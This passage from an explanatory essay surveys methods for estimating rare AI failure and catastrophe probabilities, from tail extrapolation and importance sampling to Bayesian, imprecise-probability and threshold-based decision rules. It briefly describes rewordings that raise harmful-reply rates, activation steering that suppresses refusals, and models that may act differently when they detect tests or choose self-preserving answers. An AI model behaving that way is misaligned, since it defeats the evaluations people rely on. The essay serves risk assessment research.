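Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a query would push the probability of a telltale keyword above a set level, when such queries were too rare to expect one in the test. These forecasts were off by a factor of about six on average. This kind of forecast is closer to what a regulator needs, because it estimates a failure rate from a test that may contain no failures.

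### When real prompts break the trend

The forecasts did worse on prompts that real people had written. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method on user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

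They identify two assumptions that can fail. The tail may curve, or the test may miss a rare kind of query that turns up in use. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that an algorithm had optimized against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The scores of the ordinary prompts carried little information about the attacks.

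This may explain why the original forecasts were more often too high than too low. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about a substance from the same instructions, so the test and the simulated deployment contained the same kinds of query, although real users are more varied.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about three. But a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, training without a safeguard against this problem made the forecasts more accurate but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%.

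### Making rare outputs common

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by making the rare event happen often and then correcting for the increased frequency. Suppose an altered version of a model gives harmful replies in 200 of 1,000 attempts at a query. If the original model is 100,000 times less likely to produce each of those replies, each counts as 10⁻⁵ of a failure. The estimated rate for the original is 200 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000, or two in a million. Estimating that rate by counting the original model's failures would take millions of attempts.

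The estimate is right on average over many repetitions if the altered version can produce every harmful reply the original can. But a single estimate can be far too low. If most of the original's failures are of a kind the altered version almost never produces, 1,000 attempts will probably miss them.

An early study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), applied this idea to inputs rather than replies. It estimated how often a random input would make a tiny model, with one, two or four layers, choose a particular token (a word or part of a word). The study ran about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could then run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually miss even a one-in-100,000 event.

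Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that led to the chosen token. They compared these with methods that extrapolate from the model's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. One extrapolation method splits each input's activations into a part that favors the chosen token and a remainder, then pairs every first part with every remainder, so 65,000 inputs yield about four billion artificial cases. This works if the two parts vary independently, the same assumption engineers make when they multiply the failure rates of two pumps. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

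Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same range of probabilities. They point out that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no input that produces the token, so its estimate is zero, while the recombining method tends to overestimate because the parts are not independent. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust the estimates before scoring them, but a developer wouldn't have those probabilities.

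Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into stages. If one in ten of the cases that reach each of six stages passes it, one in a million will pass all six, and a researcher can measure each stage with a modest sample. They apply this to activations, using a fitted distribution that may differ from the real one. Their method was more accurate than the recombining method in two of the three models when underestimates and overestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombining method could do better because it erred on the high side. The choice of method therefore depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger would be worse.

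Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their study, have since tried to estimate such probabilities without running any inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated how a simple network's weights transform the whole distribution of inputs, layer by layer. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, they estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error under 30%. But these networks had random weights, and the method's guarantees don't cover trained networks, which are the ones that matter for safety.

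### Harmful replies from larger models

By 2026 researchers could use importance sampling on full replies from ordinary chat models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) showed why a single reply to each query isn't enough. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

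They then made unsafe versions of several models by adding to their activations a pattern that made refusals less likely. With these versions, they could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain sampling needed.

They also found that rewording a request could change the rate enormously. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷. A rewording with much the same meaning raised it to 19%, about 200,000 times higher. The lower figure is uncertain, because the 10,000 replies they used as a check are too few to confirm a rate near one in a million. Even so, an assessor who reports "one in a million" for a single wording knows little about how often the model would reply harmfully if thousands of people made the same request in their own words.

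In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a safe model complies with a harmful request. They measure compliance in a series of models between the safe one and an unsafe version of it, then extrapolate to the safe one. They say this needs up to 30 times fewer replies than plain sampling. They base that comparison on how well the estimates separated requests the safe model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the method can rank requests, but weaker evidence that its estimated rates are accurate. They also warn that the trend they extrapolate may not hold elsewhere.

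### Conservative Bayesian inference

Unlike these methods, conservative Bayesian inference uses what engineers know about how a system was built. Bishop and colleagues developed it for safety-critical software, and it combines a limited amount of this knowledge with a record of failure-free operation. The assessor states one or two beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some goal. Many prior distributions fit those beliefs. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic result after the tests.

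*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives two examples of assessors' beliefs about a robot that has entered an unsafe state. One assessor is 80% confident that the robot can't fail catastrophically from that state. Another is 90% confident that the chance of catastrophic failure is below 0.001.

The first assessor has said nothing about the other 20%, so the method assigns all of it to the failure rate that makes failure on the next run most likely. A very high rate would probably have shown up in testing, and a very low one would add little risk. After 1,000 failure-free runs, the worst rate is about 1 in 920. A robot with that rate has a 34% chance of completing 1,000 runs without failure, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the robot has that rate falls from 20% to 7.8%. The chance of failure on the next run is then 7.8% of 1 in 920, or about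 1 in 12,000.

The table repeats this calculation for both assessors and adds someone who starts with a uniform prior.

| Failure-free runs | 80% sure that failure is impossible | 90% sure that the rate is below 0.001 | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 9.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 1,000 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 10,000 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
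| 100,000 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The first assessor's estimate falls below one in a million after about 85,000 runs, whereas the uniform prior takes a million. The second assessor's estimate never falls below one in 1,000, because a rate just under 0.001 is consistent with their stated belief and the method uses the worst case. Testing removes their doubt about much higher rates but can't support a stricter claim than their original one. The uniform prior is more pessimistic than the second assessor's belief after 100 runs and less pessimistic after 10,000. Whether a prior is conservative therefore depends on the data and the claim, a point made in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

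The second assessor's belief is still useful for weaker claims. They need 83 failure-free runs to be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100, compared with about 300 under the rule of three.

The method uses confidence levels like 80%, which are much easier to check than one in a million. Engineers could check how many of the systems they had called "80% likely to be free of this fault" later turned out to have it. The result is also not very sensitive to overconfidence. If the first assessor should have said 60%, the estimated failure rate would be only 2.4 times higher. In the 1977 experiments, people made far larger errors when they gave odds of a million to one.

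*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to self-driving cars, combining road tests with evidence from design and verification. The approach also suits staged deployment, in which a developer expands a system's use step by step. If the first assessor's system has run *n* times without failing, the expected number of failures in the next *n* runs is at most about 0.085. A developer could therefore double the system's use at each stage while keeping the expected number of failures in the next stage low.

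Language models are a harder case. An assessor would struggle to defend 80% confidence that a chat model can never give a harmful reply, because small models gave one to so many requests after enough attempts. The assessor would need a belief of the second kind, and to reach an estimate of one in a million, they would have to be fairly confident that the rate is already below that. They would only have to state 90% confidence, but few such claims are ever settled, so it would be hard to check whether the 90% was justified.

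### What these estimates take for granted

Nobody has yet checked these methods on a large model at the probabilities that matter most. The table shows how far each study could compare its estimates with a direct count.

| Study | Quantity estimated | Rarest level checked | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Risk of the worst query | 1 query in 90,000 | The tail stays straight, and the test includes every risky kind of query |
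| Wu and Hilton | Chance of one token, in tiny models | About 1 in a billion | The search finds the inputs that matter, or the activations follow a simple distribution |
| Angell and colleagues | Chance of a harmful reply to one query | About 1 in 10,000 | The unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Chance of a harmful reply to one query | About 1 in 100,000 | The trend continues to the original model |

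All of these methods also need a scorer that recognizes failures, usually another language model. False alarms are a serious problem when the true rate is tiny. If one in a million replies is harmful and the scorer wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a plain count of flagged replies will be about 100 times too high. People can recheck the flagged replies, but not the millions that the scorer passed. Missing half of all failures only halves the estimate, but missing a whole kind of failure could leave out the worst ones.

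Test inputs must also resemble real use. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when queries in deployment differ from those in testing, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. Replaying recent conversations helps, although people may use a more capable model for new things. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see these conversations because they are private, so the best evidence about a model is often available only to the company that built it.

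Finally, the model must behave the same way in tests as in use. OpenAI found that its models mistook real conversations for evaluations about as often as they identified replayed ones as evaluations, which wasn't true of traditional tests. This makes the replays more realistic, but a model might still behave differently when it does notice a test. If an assessor gives this a 1% chance, and thinks the failure rate in use would then be one in 1,000, their estimate of the overall rate can't be below 10⁻⁵, however many tests the model passes.

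### From bad outputs to catastrophe

Even a perfectly measured rate of bad outputs is not a probability of catastrophe, because most bad outputs do little or no damage. If one reply in a million is harmful and the model answers a billion queries a day, it produces about 365,000 harmful replies a year. In most of these cases, the user was only curious, the instructions were wrong or the same information was easy to find elsewhere. For example, the harmful sentence about chlorine gas that Jones and colleagues scored just names two household products.

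To claim that the yearly risk of catastrophe is below one in a million, a developer would have to argue that a harmful reply has, on average, less than about a 3 × 10⁻¹² chance of leading to a catastrophe. Nobody can measure that chance, so relying on the measured rate of harmful replies replaces one extreme judgment with an even more extreme one. Risk models can break the path from reply to harm into steps, but someone still has to estimate the probabilities of the steps that happen outside the AI model.

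The average failure rate over all queries can also be a poor measure of how well a model resists dangerous users, because they don't send random queries. If a request gets a useful answer once in 10,000 attempts, someone who can repeat it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of getting one, though they would still have to recognize it. They can also try different wordings.

Counting failures per query might miss some routes to catastrophe. A user could split a dangerous project into many questions whose answers all look harmless. A model acting as an agent might misuse a kind of access it never had during testing. Jones and colleagues forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, but they caution that a model might act differently in open-ended situations. Because all copies of a model share the same weights, a situation that makes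 one copy fail could also make thousands fail together, and an average failure rate per query doesn't reveal this.

Measured rates are more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for estimating the risk from either one. If a new version helps with a certain kind of attack ten times as often as the old one, and nothing else about its answers or users has changed, the risk from that help is about ten times higher. A developer can know this ratio without knowing either risk. The comparison fails if the new version's answers are also more useful to an attacker, which is likely when the new version is more capable.

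## Making decisions without a single probability

A developer who knows only that one version of a model is ten times as risky as another still has to decide whether to release either. If nobody can defend a risk estimate such as one in a million, an assessor can report something weaker than a single probability, or the developer can use a decision rule that doesn't need one.

### A die with three hidden faces

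Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses a six-sided die to explain what an assessor can report. Someone has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. Extrapolating from the visible faces gives a 1/3 chance of rolling a star. Treating each hidden face as equally likely to be starred or blank gives 2.5/6, or about 42%. Both answers are reasonable, and they differ only because the assumptions about the hidden faces differ.

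An interval doesn't need such an assumption. If all three hidden faces are blank, the chance of a star is 1/6, and if all three have stars, it is 4/6. The observer can report "between 1/6 and 4/6", and the width of that interval, 3/6, is the share of faces they haven't seen.

Philosophers call this approach imprecise probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, a set of probability distributions represents a person's beliefs, and the person updates every distribution in the set when new evidence arrives. The lowest and highest probabilities the set gives an event are called its lower and upper probabilities. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, suggest explaining the two ends of such a range with familiar events. For example, 25% is the chance of two heads in two coin flips, and 50%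 is the chance of heads in one flip. For a range from one in a million to one in 1,000, the low end is about the chance of 20 heads in a row, and the high end is about the chance of ten in a row.

Intervals also show how much evidence an extreme probability requires. Suppose the die has a million faces and the observer has seen 999,000 of them, all blank. Without assuming that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, the observer can say only that the chance of a star is between 0 and 1 in 1,000. To lower the upper end to 1 in a million, the observer would have to see all but one face. The rule of three gives tighter bounds from fewer observations because it assumes that the tests resemble real use.

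If the set of distributions is too broad, the interval may never narrow, a problem called belief inertia. However many tests pass without a failure, some prior in the set still makes failure on the next one likely. Bradley argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022) that a large class of imprecise beliefs doesn't have this problem. For instance, an assessor could allow only priors from a standard family that carry as much weight as two earlier tests. The probability of failure on the next test then starts anywhere between 0 and 1. After 1,000 tests without a failure, it is between 0 and 0.2%, but lowering the upper end to one in a million would take two million such tests.

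Even an interval that accurately reflects someone's uncertainty can be too wide to act on. If a ticket that pays $1 for a star costs 40 cents, an interval from 17% to 67% doesn't settle whether to buy it. A cautious person might use the lower end and refuse, and a bolder one might use the middle and buy. For an AI catastrophe, the interval could easily run from a negligible risk to an intolerable one, and the decision would then depend entirely on which part of the interval the decision-maker chose.

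### Leaving some belief uncommitted

Belief functions describe the same die by dividing up one unit of belief. The observer commits 1/6 to a star and 2/6 to a blank, and leaves 3/6 uncommitted. Lohn uses "Belief" for the evidence in favor of an outcome, which is 1/6 for a star, and "Plausibility" for one minus the evidence against it, which is 4/6. Here the two numbers match the ends of the interval, but they aren't always limits on a probability, especially after an analyst has combined the judgments of experts who disagree.

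For AI risks, Lohn proposes asking experts for three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. To convert these into a single probability, Lohn divides the first number by the sum of the first two. An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 therefore gets the same probability, 25%, as one who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996.

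Two experts can give the same extreme probability even if one is far more undecided than the other. Suppose each expert divides a total weight of 1 between the event happening, the event not happening, and being undecided. One might answer 10⁻⁶, 0.999999 and 0, and another 10⁻⁹, 0.001 and about 0.999. If they had to give a single probability, and split the undecided weight in proportion to the other two, both would say "one in a million", although the second expert left almost all of the weight undecided.

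An analyst can also allow for the chance that an expert is unreliable by multiplying the first two numbers by the expert's reliability and adding the amount removed to ignorance. If the first expert is 99.9% reliable, the Plausibility of a catastrophe rises from one in a million to about one in 1,000. Assuming the worst if an argument is flawed, as Littlewood and Strigini advise, gives the same result.

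Combining several experts' judgments is harder. Suppose two experts put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20%, and an analyst combines their answers with the standard method, Dempster's rule. If the analyst counts the rest of each answer as ignorance, the combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If the analyst counts it as Belief that there will be no catastrophe, the result is about 4%.

Extreme judgments can produce stranger results. Suppose an accident had one of three causes. One expert is 99.9999% sure of the first cause, another is 99.9999% sure of the second, and both give the third one chance in a million. Dempster's rule multiplies their numbers, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest. The third cause is the only one both experts consider possible, so the rule makes it certain. Yager's rule instead treats the contradiction as ignorance and assigns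 almost no belief to any particular cause. Lohn acknowledges that combination rules can give paradoxical results and that no single rule is always best.

The three numbers are also elicited judgments, and Lohn advises policymakers to be as skeptical of them as of probabilities. The numbers may be even harder to check than probabilities, which an analyst can compare with how often events happen. No event would show that an expert's ignorance was 0.9 rather than 0.99.

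Possibility measures, which Lohn mentions only briefly, score outcomes by how possible they remain given the evidence. At least one outcome must score 1, and a group of outcomes gets the score of its highest-scoring member. A blank on the die would score 1 and a star 4/6. The certainty of an outcome is one minus the score of its opposite. Since a blank scores 1, the certainty of a star would be zero, even though the observer has seen a star. Possibility measures can't represent evidence for two opposite outcomes at once.

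Possibility measures can also hide risks that add up. If 1,000 separate routes to a catastrophe each have a possibility of 10⁻⁶, their combined possibility is still 10⁻⁶, whereas 1,000 probabilities of that size could add up to one in 1,000. A possibility measure is therefore better for recording whether anything rules an event out than for estimating how often it will happen.

### Ratings, bands and comparisons

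An assessor can also keep the single number and rate the knowledge behind it. Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, developed such ratings with Roger Flage. They call knowledge strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts agree, and people understand how the events come about. They call it weak if one or more of these conditions clearly fails. Wilson and colleagues stress that the rating doesn't measure the quality of the assessment. A careful study can be rated weak because it has little data and still be better than a careless study with plenty of data.

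A reader who sees "10⁻⁶, weak knowledge" knows that the estimate is unreliable but not how to act on it. The true figure might be ten times higher or 10,000 times higher, and a regulator with a limit of 10⁻⁵ needs to know which. Almost every estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe would also get the lowest rating, so the ratings would do little to help readers tell better estimates from worse ones.

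Order-of-magnitude bands give the regulator more information, especially if experts spread their confidence across several bands. In the table's invented example, the expert never has to state a confidence below 1%.

| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Expert's confidence in this band | Least it adds to the average | Most it adds to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | 60% | 0 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
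| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | 30% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | 9% | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻² | 1% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |

This expert thinks the risk is probably below one in a million, but their average probability is at least 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and could be as high as 1.1 × 10⁻². Nearly all of that average comes from the top band, so an interviewer should spend most of the time asking what kind of world the expert has in mind for the 1% they placed there. The weakness of this method is that the choice of bands influences the answer. If the highest band began at 10⁻³, an expert might well put more than 1% in it.

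Some people can compare probabilities that they can't quantify. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities can't be given a number, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* recounts. An expert might have no idea whether the chance of an AI-enabled pandemic is 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁷ but be confident that it is higher than the chance of an equally deadly chemical attack. That comparison is enough to choose between a precaution against the pandemic and one against the attack if both cost the same and work equally well.

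Ranking AI risks against each other doesn't show whether any of them is acceptable. If an expert judges a risk to be more or less likely than a known chance, such as 20 heads in a row, that does set a lower or upper limit on its probability, and similar comparisons helped people judge the risk from chemical plants. But if the expert's comparison is wrong, nobody will find out any sooner than if the expert had said "one in a million".

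### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such thresholds as the most common approach in AI companies' safety frameworks. They are attractive mainly because testers can look for a dangerous ability without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

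In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. They think risk thresholds are better in principle, because a model with a worrying ability may still do little harm if attackers can't access it or society has good defenses. But they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base release decisions on. They recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use risk models to find the level of ability at which risk would exceed that limit, and then rely mainly on tests for that ability.

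Suppose a company will accept an increase of at most one in 10,000 per year in the chance that terrorists obtain a biological weapon. Its risk model estimates an increase of one in 100,000 for an AI system that can explain published methods and one in 1,000 for a system that can also correct a beginner's mistakes. The company should therefore set its capability threshold between these two abilities. The estimates don't have to be very accurate, because the threshold would stay there even if both were five times too high or too low.

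A company that skips the first two steps still accepts some level of risk without stating it. Its thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons might allow very different risks without anyone noticing. Stating the level would at least let people argue about it, and they would certainly disagree. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹.

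Linking thresholds to risk estimates also gives a company that wants a lenient threshold a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people about different steps of an attack, so that no one person can steer the overall estimate. They also want risk estimates to inform decisions without settling them. For example, if an estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

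### Margins, worst cases and proofs

Engineers often avoid probabilities by assuming that something has already gone wrong. A manufacturer must show that an airliner can climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff, however rarely that happens. Nuclear regulators ask whether a reactor's emergency cooling would still protect the core if a pipe broke and the safety systems suffered their most damaging single failure at the same time. Touzet and colleagues call this deterministic analysis, and its result is a pass or a fail.

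The US Navy's SUBSAFE program certifies submarines almost entirely without probabilities. Engineers must provide evidence from observations, measurements or tests that the hull will stay watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding. The program doesn't accept probabilistic risk assessments as evidence, because nobody can verify them. Engineers have used probabilities only for new hazards without a record, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries.

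An AI developer can use the same approach to limit damage. If an agent can spend no more than $10,000 from an account, it can't lose more than that from the account, however often it misbehaves. A developer can also add a safety margin. If a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of a set of tasks, and tests might underestimate its ability by up to 20 percentage points, the developer can restrict any model that scores 40% or more.

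But somebody has to decide which accidents are credible and how large the margin should be. Leaving an accident off the list has the same effect on the design as giving it a probability of zero. A margin can also be falsely reassuring if nobody understands the failure, as with the "safety factor of three" that NASA officials saw in the Shuttle's eroded O-rings. Touzet and colleagues point out that no one can write a complete list of credible accidents for a general-purpose AI system, or test directly for loss of control. If assessors include everything they can imagine, the worst case is always human extinction and no system passes.

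Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms are so severe that only a probability of zero is acceptable, and they call for research on AI systems whose safety developers can prove. A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, which testing can't do. Developers can already prove limited properties of ordinary software, for example that a program never sends an agent's payment without a person's approval. They can't yet prove such properties of a large model's behavior, because nobody has a full description of how the model works.

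Even a correct proof applies only when its assumptions hold. The proof about payments doesn't cover a stolen password, a faulty chip, or an employee who approves every request without reading it. Some properties are also hard to define. A developer might prove that a filter checks every reply, but proving that it catches every dangerous reply would first require a precise definition of "dangerous".

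### Writing the scenario first

All of these methods depend on people thinking of what could go wrong. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose giving that job to a separate team, which writes detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened. A second group, with experience in insurance underwriting, estimates how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. An agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and repeats the process with a new story.

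Part of this already exists for terrorism. A US government insurance program has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers did not have to estimate the probability of the attack. Carpenter and colleagues would add that estimate.

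The expected yearly loss from a type of catastrophe is its yearly rate multiplied by the average loss. If underwriters give a newly imagined catastrophe a rate of one in 1,000 years and a loss of $100 billion, it adds $100 million a year to the total expected loss. An analyst who looks only at past events will probably leave that amount out. Imagined scenarios can also suggest precautions, because a detailed story shows where someone could have stopped the disaster.

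Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to be independent so that underwriters can reject a frightening but far-fetched story. They acknowledge several limits. Writers may keep returning to familiar or dramatic dangers, one catastrophe can set off others, and a misaligned AI system might choose a plan that people haven't published. The estimates also can't be checked against outcomes, since the events haven't happened. Their model assumes that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, which isn't true if the estimates share a mistake.

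The proposal therefore addresses missing causes better than it addresses the difficulty of judging extreme probabilities, and detail may make that difficulty worse. If a type of attack has a yearly probability of 10⁻⁴ and could happen in 10,000 equally likely ways, each version has a probability of 10⁻⁸. An underwriter who reads a vivid account of one version may give a probability that fits the whole type. If the agency then adds up many such numbers, its total will be far too high. The agency could ask about types of event and use the stories only as examples, but it would still be asking for a very small probability.

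### The probability implied by a choice

Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, think that refusing to give a number achieves little, because people's choices imply one anyway. Suppose releasing a model would bring $1 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion. If the developer wants the best average result for society, releasing the model makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is below one in a million. A developer who releases it is acting as if the probability is below that threshold, even if their safety report gives no number.

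Other choices can narrow the range. If the developer also refuses to pay $10 million for a safeguard that would halve the risk, they are acting as if the probability were below 2 × 10⁻⁸. If they then spend $5 billion on a different safeguard with the same effect, they are acting as if it were above 10⁻⁵. Someone who started from a single probability would have noticed that these choices contradict each other and that the same protection was available for $10 million.

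The philosopher Adam Elga has made a related argument against intervals, which can be applied to the partly seen die. Suppose a person is offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the die shows a star and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the die shows a star and loses $10 if it doesn't. A cautious person whose interval for a star runs from 1/6 to 4/6 might refuse both, because the first bet loses money on average if the probability is 4/6, and the second does if it is 1/6. But taking both guarantees a profit of $5, and anyone with a single probability would accept at least one of them.

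One reply is that the person should plan both choices together. Elga objects that once the first bet is over, it shouldn't affect whether the second is worth taking. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* argues that Elga hasn't made the case against imprecise beliefs. Either way, the example shows only that one way of using an interval can waste money, not that everyone must have an exact probability.

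The claim that choices imply probabilities also has limits. Releasing a model implies only an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe the developer believes in, so that probability could be 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻¹². Even the upper limit depends on what the developer cares about. A company that counts only its own possible losses, of perhaps $100 billion, could release the same model while believing that the probability of catastrophe was almost 1%. A developer might also be following a law or a promise without weighing expected gains and losses. Even if an observer could work out exactly what the developer believed, that would not be evidence that the belief was correct.

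The calculation is more useful before the choice, when it gives a break-even probability, here one in a million. The developer can then ask whether the evidence supports a risk below that level, without first choosing a single estimate. If a defensible interval runs from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, the answer is yes and the exact figure doesn't matter. If it runs from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴, a developer who releases the model is relying on the lower part of the interval and should have to explain why.
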